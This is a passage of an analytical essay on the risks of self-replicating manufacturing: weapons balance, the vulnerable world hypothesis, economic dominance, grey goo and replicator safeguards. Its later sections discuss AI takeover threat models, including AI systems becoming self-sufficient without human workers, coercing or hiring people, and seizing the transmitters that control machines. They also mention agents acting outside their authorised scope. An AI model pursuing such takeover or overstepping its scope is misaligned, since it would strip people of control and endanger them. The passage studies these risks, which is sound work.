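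Missile defence probably does not follow this pattern. In a standard model that they cite, the expected number of hits on a target is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it aims at, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. With 100 missiles, 200 interceptors, P = 0.7 and Q = 0.5, the defender should expect 4.5 hits. If both sides multiply their stocks by ten, it should expect 45. To bring the number back below five, the defender needs about 4,000 interceptors, which is 20 times as many as before against an attack only ten times as large.

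Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against swarms of drones might eventually work more like guarding a border. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate with one another and take on several attackers in turn, so enough of them might cover the air around it. Until defenders have that many, larger swarms would help the attacker.

Real conflicts are more complicated than these models, and researchers have tested few of the general claims about new weapons. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues point out in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most writers on the subject have assumed, without checking, that new technology makes attacking easier than defending.

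### Where cheap defences work

The reply that defence gets cheaper too is convincing for some threats and weak for others.

| Threat | Does cheap defensive production help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land invasion | Yes, if there is enough of it | Defenders can eventually cover the whole border |
| Small drones | Probably | Interceptors can cost less than their targets |
| Missiles | Partly | Some get through, and larger attacks bring more hits |
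| Nuclear weapons | Very little | A single hit can destroy a city |
| Engineered diseases | Partly | Masks and filters block many germs, but cures need research |

For diseases, the important distinction is between general and specific protection. A respirator works even if nobody has identified the germ, while a treatment has to match it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that finding a matching treatment may be hard even for a defender with better technology. It gives the example of an AI protein-prediction model that cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model.

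Defences also have to be in the right place before the attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 FPV drones, worth about $117,000 in total, to damage or destroy more than 40 aircraft at five Russian airbases. Just Security values the aircraft at more than $7 billion. Russia could easily have afforded to spend more than $117,000 guarding them. Cheap production would make it affordable to protect every airfield, power station and bridge, but somebody would still have to recognise the threat first.

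### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some weapons might be so destructive that even a very good defence would fail too often. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

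He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless at least one of three current conditions changes: governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, countries have no dependable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

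Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true without implying an existential catastrophe. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom describes a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the bomb is hard to make. If it had been easy, a small fraction of people would have used it, and that could have been enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

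The number of groups able to attack matters as much as their intentions. Suppose that each group able to make a devastating weapon has a 1-in-10,000 chance of using it in any year. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 1%. With 10,000 groups, an attack in that period is almost certain, even though no individual group is more likely to attack.

Cheap manufacturing could increase the number of groups able to make weapons by lowering the price of equipment. It would not by itself supply a design, restricted materials or a way to avoid the police. The danger is therefore greatest for weapons where money is the main obstacle. Governments can still control access to the knowledge or materials when those are the main obstacle.

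Cheap manufacturing could also give powerful countries stronger reasons to attack, which Bostrom treats as a separate kind of vulnerability. Some scholars think peace has lasted partly because conquest is no longer profitable. An economy that depends on skilled people is hard to seize, because they can flee or refuse to work. Bostrom suggests that automated manufacturing could make conquest profitable again by making physical resources more valuable. Automated factories could use captured mines and sunny land without local workers. But many countries have enough ore and sunlight to expand a long way before they would gain much from taking anyone else's.

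Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom thinks that general protection against black balls would take far more surveillance and much stronger global government than exist today.

Narrower controls may be enough for particular dangers. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the equipment. Governments could likewise let people buy the products of self-replicating machines but not the machines themselves. This would limit how many people could make weapons, but it would also leave a few companies, and the governments that license them, in control of most of the world's industry.

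### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, asks whether a country could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. He describes his conclusions as tentative.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts twice as large as the other stays twice as large. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI can do all mental and physical work, because countries could then manufacture their workers. If a larger economy also grows faster than a smaller one, an early lead gets bigger.

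He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate kY, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. Suppose two countries start with sizes of 1 and 0.5, and k is 0.05. The larger one grows at 5% a year at first and the smaller one at 2.5%.

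| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 |

The larger country's share of the two countries' combined output rises only from 67% to 75% in the first ten years, but reaches 95% after 19 years. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 20, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then.

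If both countries doubled their output every year, the fourfold lead that Binder expects from a two-year head start would stay fourfold. The lead keeps growing only if the leader's machines become better or cheaper sooner than its rival's, so the argument depends on how well a country can keep its technology to itself.

### Trade and missing industries

Davidson considers several objections to his argument, starting with trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country had the same technology, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead.

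He thinks an AI leader could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. He presumably applies the increase to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give 200%. The ratio would rise from 1/3 to 8/3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

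But no country makes everything it needs. Chips, for example, pass through many essential steps in different countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate the missing ones. Davidson imagines that this might cut output to a third everywhere. The leader would still have more than half of what was left. Output would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or about seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to stop.

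This answer assumes that output falls by the same proportion everywhere. Suppose the leader starts with 55% of world output, and its output then falls to a third of its former level while the rest of the world's falls to half. The leader's share drops to about 45%, so it no longer outproduces the rest of the world combined. A country that depended on others for chips or gearboxes could lose its majority in this way, so closure matters as much for a national economy as for a lunar factory.

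### Copying and the fear of a precedent

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Physical products are also hard to protect, because a rival needs only one robot to take apart and study.

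The leading country's own companies would also spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by directing workers in German factories, for example. Those factories would then build the first advanced robots, which would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales, and Chinese competitors might take the business.

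Davidson therefore concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar group. A small group that had seized power might also try to stop the spread, since it could overrule companies that wanted to sell the technology.

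Even allies might hesitate to join such an effort, because it would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy and 51 of them cut off and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against cutting anyone off. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the winners together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions or companies from breaking away.

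A lead could also become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after others copied its technology. It is unclear whether rivals with a large share of world output would let this happen.

### Could a company do it?

A single company would find it easier than a country to keep its methods secret. Davidson gives an example in which a company gets sole control of the best AI and builds up $1 trillion of factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and the company has nine months before anyone catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach

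$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

If it doubled only once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, the company would have less than $1.7 trillion after nine months. He originally bet against monthly doubling but later found it more plausible, because very rapid progress in AI software might come first and improve the robots. The company would also have to persuade or evade its own government for the whole nine months while building an industrial base that could supply an army.

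### War and nuclear deterrence

Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his analysis, but countries might not peacefully accept falling behind. If a rival's advantage grows every year, a government that expects to lose a later war has a reason to fight now. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the similar argument that countries are more tempted to attack first when attacking is easier than defending.

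Nuclear weapons make economic size less decisive. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States cannot simply dictate to it. *Swords and Shields* describes the view that nuclear weapons are the ultimate defensive weapon, because a country that has them can always retaliate. A smaller nuclear power could therefore stay independent even if its economy fell far behind.

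A nuclear arsenal protects a country only as long as it could survive a first strike. Bostrom writes that the Cold War would have been much more dangerous if either side could have tracked the other's missile submarines. A country that built thousands of times as many sensors and undersea drones might be able to track its rivals' submarines, and those rivals might attack before it finished.

### Rulers who do not need their people

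The same growth could make governments less accountable to their own citizens. Binder argues that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped make rulers accountable. A fully automated state would get its income from machines and could also use them to fight. It would have less reason to listen to its citizens, because they could no longer pressure it by refusing to work or serve in the military.

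Binder compares such a state to one funded by oil. A ruler with oil revenue does not need to bargain with taxpayers, and he writes that such rulers often ignore their people. He cites no studies for this comparison, and the evidence is mixed.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This fits Binder's argument but does not prove that oil was the cause, since oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from natural resources grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, and its parliament controls how much of the oil money the government spends.

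History also gives some support to the idea that rulers' dependence on soldiers limits their power. Britain gave the vote to almost all men in 1918, after a war in which it had conscripted many who could not vote. In 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Machines that followed every order would remove this check on a coup, though rulers would have to worry about whether the machines would remain obedient.

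The danger may be even greater than in oil states, where rulers still depend on people in other ways. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of new spending on wages, housing and other benefits to prevent unrest. Human police and soldiers might have been unwilling to put down their neighbours. A ruler with automated police would have less need to buy support. But cheap production would also make support cheaper to buy, so even a selfish ruler might keep everyone comfortable without giving them any say.

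Norway's example suggests that a country with strong courts, free elections and civilian control of the army before automation might keep them afterwards, while a dictatorship would have even less reason to reform. But Norway has always depended on workers and taxpayers, so its example can't show how well such institutions would hold up in a state that needed neither.

### Who would pay for safety

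Ownership also affects whether surplus output will pay for safety work. One reason a single large owner might spend more than many small ones is that it would receive more of the benefit. Suppose a programme costs $1 trillion and prevents expected losses of $5 trillion, which would fall on people in proportion to their wealth. An owner with 10% of the world's wealth would save $500 billion, which is less than the programme costs. An owner with half would save $2.5 trillion and could profit from paying for it alone.

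A pandemic now threatens a factory owner's income because it kills or sickens workers and customers. It would do much less damage to a business that ran without either. The owner of such a business might pay for private shelters and medicines but see little reason to provide respirators for billions of people who produced nothing the business needed.

Several competing owners would face a different problem. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output so that they can keep up with one another. In the earlier example based on American manufacturing, spending a tenth of output on safety lowered growth from 40% to 35.2% a year. After ten years, a rival that spent nothing on safety would have

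e^((0.40 − 0.352) × 10) = 1.6

times as much capital as the careful owner. If growth sped up with size, as in Davidson's equation, the gap would become larger still. A tax or treaty that made every owner spend the same share would remove this penalty, but only a government strong enough to collect the money from the owners could enforce it.

The owner could also use some of the surplus to make their position harder to challenge. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe could include a permanent tyranny even if nobody died. An owner who spent heavily on asteroid defence and vaccines could still raise existential risk by using the same factories to establish one.

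## Machines that operate without people

Cheap weapons and permanent tyranny are dangerous because of what people decide to do with their factories. Self-replicating machines could also cause great harm without anyone choosing it. They might accidentally keep copying themselves after their owners wanted them to stop. Or the AI systems that run the factories might have goals that conflict with human welfare, and might no longer need human workers.

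Accidental replication and AI systems turning against people have different causes, though writers often conflate them. A machine without intelligence could replicate by accident if it could find everything it needed in its surroundings. AI systems could turn against people even if every machine copied itself exactly when and where its designers intended.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined robots the size of bacteria that could consume almost any living thing. They would spread on the wind and could destroy the biosphere within days, a danger he named "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast this could happen.

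Such machines would consume living matter because it supplies both energy and carbon, the main ingredient of many of the proposed designs. Ordinary rock has very little of either. Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slowed the replicators down, their total mass would grow as

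M(t) = M₀ e^(t/100),

with t in seconds. One replicator would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and all living things together contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. Growing from one to the other would take about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Several things would slow the replicators down. Wind carries dust at about 10 metres a second, so replicators that started in one place would take about three weeks to reach the far side of the Earth. This would slow an accident more than an attack, because an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut the time to about 40 minutes. Scarce elements would also cause delays, as they did in the designs for a lunar factory. Some of Drexler's machine parts are 8% sulphur, but the human body, which Freitas used to represent living things, is only 0.2% sulphur. Collecting enough sulphur could make each copy take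 41 times as long.

Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would take 100 megajoules, about as much energy as burning five kilograms of wood releases. This energy would end up as heat, and the Earth loses heat faster only when it gets hotter. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in seconds, is

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

E is the heat from that doubling, in joules; T is the surface temperature, in kelvins; and the last number is the power of the sunlight that warms the Earth, in watts.

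| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 39°C | 7 weeks |
| 92°C, when water boils | 2 weeks |

Freitas concluded that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and that faster ones would be easier to detect because they would give off more heat. His own figures suggest that 20 months is too long. The 20-month figure assumes 5 × 10²³ joules of heat, but he estimates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules, which would take about four months at the same rate of heating. That is still more than 1,000 times as long as the two hours in the simple calculation.

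Heat would not limit the replicators until there were many of them, about 50 million tonnes in one of Freitas's examples. He therefore recommended that satellites watch for small hot spots, which would appear long before the whole planet warmed. Replicators could avoid this detection by growing very slowly, but then plants might grow back as fast as the machines consumed them. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to overcome regrowth.

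### Dust that blocks the sun

One of Freitas's other scenarios leaves much less time to respond. Floating replicators about half a micrometre wide might build themselves almost entirely from gases in the air, using sunlight for power. Starting from a single machine, they could block 1% of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days, which is roughly when existing instruments would detect them. They could cover the whole sky about 3.5 hours later. More sensitive dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but at the same growth rate that would give only about 14 hours of warning.

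Freitas proposed a defence against the dust that uses tiny robots that carry nets and cannot copy themselves. People would launch 88 kilograms of these robots from each of a million sites, and the robots would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The dust would already have covered the sky by then, but its machines would be shading one another and would no longer be multiplying exponentially, so the robots could catch up.

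He wrote that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection. Detecting the dust would help only if people had already built and stored defences against it. Freitas and Merkle report that the computer scientist Bill Joy thought a defence of this kind would itself be too dangerous to deploy. Nobody has built a replicator that could do any of this, and some scientists doubt that machines can assemble products molecule by molecule at all.

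Defenders could contain replicators that outnumber them. If a defensive robot takes 10 seconds to disable a replicator and a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, one kilogram of defenders can keep ten kilograms of replicators from increasing. Defenders can also prepare in advance, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Freitas warned that most of these advantages disappear if an attacker's machines multiply in secret, then stop copying and start destroying things.

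### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler later concluded that useful manufacturing does not require anything like grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing could use factories whose machines stay in fixed positions. Such a factory would double its output by making the parts for a second factory. Exponential growth needs machines that can make more machines, but they do not have to move around or find their own raw materials.

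The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny machine. It would have to travel, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry and read its own complete blueprint, break down whatever it found into simple chemicals, and build copies from them. The tiny machines inside a molecular factory would need only the last ability and would do nothing if unplugged. The other four would take extensive, deliberate engineering, so a manufacturer is very unlikely to create grey goo by mistake.

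Somebody could build a runaway self-replicating machine on purpose, but Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They were more worried about other weapons, which would be easier to build and attract more investment. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition.

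Grey goo is hard to design, but that might not protect people for long. Freitas and Merkle describe how skilled programmers publish computer viruses without releasing them, and less skilled people then download and release them. If someone published a working design for a free-living replicator, the next person would need only the equipment to make it. Freitas and Merkle therefore favoured a ban on such replicators, while allowing factories that cannot operate outside controlled conditions.

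### Large machines need steel, power and chips

Some of these conclusions also apply to an Autofac or a robot factory. Neither needs to live off its surroundings to be useful. Both also copy themselves much more slowly than molecular machines, in weeks or months instead of minutes, and are much easier to see.

Waste heat matters less at first. Keeping the Earth 4°C warmer would take about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level after nine years. Solar panels would delay this, because they run on sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway.

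The most important difference is that living matter is almost everywhere, but steel, electricity and chips are not. If a software fault made 1,000 Autofacs ignore an order to stop, and their warehouse held 2,000 starter packs of electronics, they could make at most 2,000 more machines. If they used power from the grid, an engineer could stop them sooner by disconnecting them. Such an accident could waste a lot of steel and injure people nearby, but it could not consume the biosphere.

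However, detection is a less useful defence against a fast-growing factory than against grey goo. Everybody would want to stop grey goo as soon as they saw it, but the factory's owners would profit from its growth. People could watch the factory expand for years and still disagree about whether to stop it.

### How the safeguards work

Most proposed safeguards against accidental replication keep something essential outside the machine. Freitas and Merkle helped write voluntary guidelines on this subject, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, developed in 1999 and 2000. The guidelines concern molecular machines, but the same methods could work for larger ones.

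In one method, which engineers call a broadcast architecture, a central computer outside the machine sends it instructions one step at a time, such as moving an arm or joining two parts. Unlike von Neumann's constructor, the machine carries no tape of instructions, so if the signal stops, it cannot finish its copy or start another.

Another method is to design the machine to run only on a special feedstock, such as an artificial fuel that does not exist in nature. An escaped machine could run only until its tank was empty. Imported parts impose a similar limit. If the machine cannot make its own motor controllers, for example, the number of copies cannot exceed the number of controllers that people deliver.

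The guidelines are also meant to prevent machines from evolving. Evolution requires copying errors that leave the copy able to work and pass the error on. Designers can encrypt the instructions so that even a small error scrambles the whole blueprint, making the copy fail completely instead of working slightly differently. A computer can also detect errors by checking a 256-bit code calculated from the instructions. A random error has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving this code unchanged.

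Freitas and Merkle give an example that combines several of these methods. Tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, and their number grows exponentially until they cover both surfaces. But the arms only assemble parts that people have made by another process, and their power and instructions come from outside, so an arm that fell off would be useless.

| Safeguard | What stops the copying | How it could fail |
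|---|---|---|
| Instructions from outside | Someone switches off the signal | An attacker seizes the transmitter |
| Special feedstock | The supply runs out | The machines gain the ability to make it |
| Imported parts | The supplier stops delivering them | The owner stockpiles parts or learns to make them |
| No capacity to evolve | Faulty copies do not work | A designer changes the machine on purpose |

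Freitas and Merkle call machines with such safeguards "inherently safe". The term is reasonable for protection against accidents, but it does not cover deliberate changes. Encryption stops random errors, but a designer who has the key can still change the instructions. If an AI system designs the machines, it can write a new blueprint without any mutation. Sending instructions from outside could even increase the risk, because an AI system that gained control of the transmitter would control every machine at once.

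### Closure removes the supplier's control

Engineers want self-replicating systems to have high closure, meaning that they make most of what they need themselves, because imports cost money and limit growth. But if a system makes everything it needs, no supplier can stop it by withholding supplies.

The two goals conflict most over chips and control boards. In the earlier example of a $100,000 machining cell, these make up more than half the cost of the imports, so the owner has the strongest reason to make the parts that give a supplier the most control. Restricting the iron frame would be a poor safeguard, since almost anyone can supply or make one.

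Cutting off imports also limits growth more effectively than it stops existing machines. Suppose an owner has 1,000 machines and enough imported parts for another 500. If the supplier stops deliveries, the number of machines cannot rise above 1,500. But if the imported parts last ten years, most of those machines could keep working for years. Cutting off their power or instructions would stop them at once, unless they had their own power stations and stored their own plans.

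Requiring a cheap part from a single approved maker might preserve some control without slowing growth much. For example, a $100 security chip in every machining cell would add only 0.1% to the cell's cost. This would work as long as the owner had no way to make chips. Once the system could make its own, it could also build controllers that ignored the security chip, and inspectors would have to check for them. The approved maker would also have enormous power over everyone who relied on these machines.

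### Human workers as the last import

A factory that still needs human operators lacks full closure. Their labour can be seen as another import, which workers can stop supplying.

AI systems run on chips in data centres. People operate the power stations, replace failed parts and make new chips. An AI system that had to keep running to achieve its goals would fail if it killed these people, so it would have a reason to cooperate with them, or at least to wait until it could replace them. A robot economy would remove that reason because machines could do the work instead.

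In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a milestone at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years, and argues that it would be a more useful milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI) because people cannot agree on whether AGI has already arrived.

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra asks what would happen if a plague killed everyone. To be self-sufficient, AI systems would have to keep their power stations running, repair their machines, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. She thinks AI systems would probably need this ability to drive humanity completely extinct.

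Rapid industrial growth could let machines operate without people sooner. Davidson and Hadshar write that, all else being equal, faster industrial growth means AI could overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

They make this point in passing and do not estimate the size of the effect, but a simple example shows how large it could be. Suppose AI systems would need 50 million robots to replace the people they depend on, and that one million robots exist now. Reaching 50 million takes between five and six doublings, which is about 17 years if the number doubles every three years but less than six years if it doubles every year. With the faster doubling, people would have much less time to find out whether the AI systems were trustworthy and to correct them if they were not. If the systems were trustworthy, the earlier date would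 not be a danger in itself.

### How soon AI systems could do without people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, expects it to take about 50 years, and thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades because it repairs itself.

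The number of robots the factories must build depends heavily on how long each one lasts. To keep ten million robots in service, they would have to replace 520 million a year if each robot lasted a week, but only two million a year if each lasted five years. Two million is within the range that Denain and Rivière considered clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Robot output is therefore a poor guide to self-sufficiency unless we also know how long the robots last and who repairs them.

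Lee's experience with delivery robots makes him cautious. About six years before the debate, he tried the small wheeled robots that Starship used to deliver lunches on a university campus, and wrote that they seemed close to spreading everywhere. The hardware worked, and the company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and low profits held them back. This is a useful warning about forecasts, although delivering cheap lunches attracts much less investment than making AI chips.

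Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production if everyone in the industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip plants than for their many small suppliers, where automation would save less money.

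Automating most of the work might still leave AI systems dependent on many people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers keep today's AI systems running, but she knows of no reliable count and would like someone to make one. If the number were 50 million, for example, and robots did 99% of the work, AI systems would still need 500,000 people. If the economy then grew tenfold and people still did 1% of the work, that number would rise to five million.

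Growth in output therefore doesn't necessarily make AI systems less dependent on people. A small industrial system with full closure could make them independent sooner than a vast one that still needed people for a few tasks. Lee points out that the remaining tasks would also be far apart. If chip-makers needed a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine to do whatever the robots could not. A compact, complete factory like the one in the lunar design would remove this difficulty, so work on closure may affect this danger more than the number of factories does.

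### Takeover without robots

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. These agents ran on computers that people built and powered, so the incidents do not show that AI systems could run factories or keep operating without human workers. But they are a reminder that an AI system can cause harm without a robot body.

AI systems could also get people to do physical work for them. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, highly capable AI systems might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone before robots take over the work. Kokotajlo expects that a robot economy run by such AI would, by default, lead to human extinction. This could happen simply because the AI systems could pursue their goals better without people, even if they did not hate them.

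Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could be enough if robots did everything else. Lee thinks it would take far more and hopes people would refuse. The number matters because 1,000 people would be much easier to coerce or recruit than a million.

Even a large workforce might not be able to resist. Workers can withhold their labour only if they realise what is happening and act together. If an AI system secretly controlled the company that paid them, most would have no reason to stop working. A worker who found out and refused alone might achieve nothing except losing their job. An AI system's dependence on workers is therefore a better protection against extinction than against takeover, since the system could seize power and keep people alive to run its power stations. A permanent takeover could still be an existential catastrophe.

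Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could carry out such a takeover if they coordinated, because they might come to outnumber people and control more resources. Automated factories would make this easier by producing more chips and equipment. But AI systems could also acquire resources through software alone, for example by earning or stealing money and using it to hire people.

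An AI system might also attack before it was fully self-sufficient. Suppose its robots could keep the power on but could not yet make chips. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would by then be about 90 times as many, and they might have built the missing chip plants. But if the robots could not keep the power on, the plan would fail almost immediately.

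Depending on people might not deter some AI systems from attacking them. A system whose goal did not require it to survive could attack even if it would soon shut down as a result. Another might underestimate how much it needed people. Either attack could kill as many people as one by a self-sufficient system.

Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI systems could replace human workers with tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, developed by directing people and robots in laboratory research. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely, while Lee thinks it might take decades. Such machines would bring back the dangers of grey goo, but with an AI system directing them. Slower growth in ordinary factories would then give people little extra time, because the AI system would mainly need a laboratory and a few people willing to work in it.

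## Choosing the order and pace of expansion

Many of the dangers of self-replicating manufacturing come from its speed or from particular products, such as missiles, while many of the benefits come from other products, such as respirators and air filters. If people made protective goods first, they might therefore gain much of the protection even while limiting how quickly the machines multiplied.

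### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban any technology with large commercial potential. He thought a ban would be hardest to enforce on technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. But governments can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies, and called this differential technological development.

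In biology, this would mean supporting work on vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a technology is very hard to contain once many people have it.

Bostrom considered a technology neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country gains an advantage from it. A general-purpose factory fits this description fairly well, so his principle is more useful for deciding what such a factory should make first than for deciding whether to build it.

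He also thought superintelligent AI should come before molecular nanotechnology, because the AI could help design defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Similarly, building more factories would not make AI trustworthy, but AI that was already trustworthy could design better equipment for them to make. This is a reason to delay rapid industrial growth until people know whether they can trust the AI that would run it.

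In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three ways one technology can reduce the risks of another. It can make the dangerous technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it with something less risky. Replacement may be the most useful for manufacturing. Ordinary automated plants can make respirators, so a programme to give everyone a mask does not need self-replicating machines.

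Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted faster progress on defences against diseases, physical attacks, hacking and misinformation. He preferred ones that many people can own and use, because these defences do not require a central authority to decide who deserves protection.

Buterin's approach suits air filters, which a school can install without anyone's permission, but not self-replicating machines. Spreading the machines widely would prevent one owner from dominating everyone else, but would also give many more groups the means to make weapons. Selling only the machines' products would avoid that risk, but would leave a few owners in control of industry.

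### What to make first, and who decides

Putting protection first delays growth. Suppose an owner's machines can double in number every year, but the owner uses all of the first year's output for repairs and protective goods. Every later doubling then comes a year late. A rival who started with the same number of machines and did not wait would have twice as many for as long as both kept doubling.

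The best goods to make first are those that have finished designs and help against many dangers, such as air filters, respirators, disease sensors and spare transformers for the power grid. Some products are harder to classify. The motors in an interceptor drone, for example, also work in an attack drone.

By default, factory owners would make whatever was most profitable. Governments could change this by promising to buy protective goods before the plants existed, as several did with Covid-19 vaccines. They could also make a licence for self-replicating machines conditional on a first delivery of such goods. Bostrom acknowledged that how much "we" can affect the order of technologies depends on who "we" are. A single government can choose the order for its own factories, but other measures are needed to slow growth elsewhere.

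### Limits on chips and other imported parts

Machines that cannot make their own controllers can multiply only as fast as someone supplies those parts. Governments could ration the parts by licensing exports, and manufacturers could refuse to sell to owners who broke agreed rules. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Only a few companies can make these chips or the equipment that produces them, so a small group of governments could enforce a limit.

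The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips would be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from a policy paper by Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese developers and wants strict controls. The paper also describes how Chinese companies get around existing controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power in other countries.

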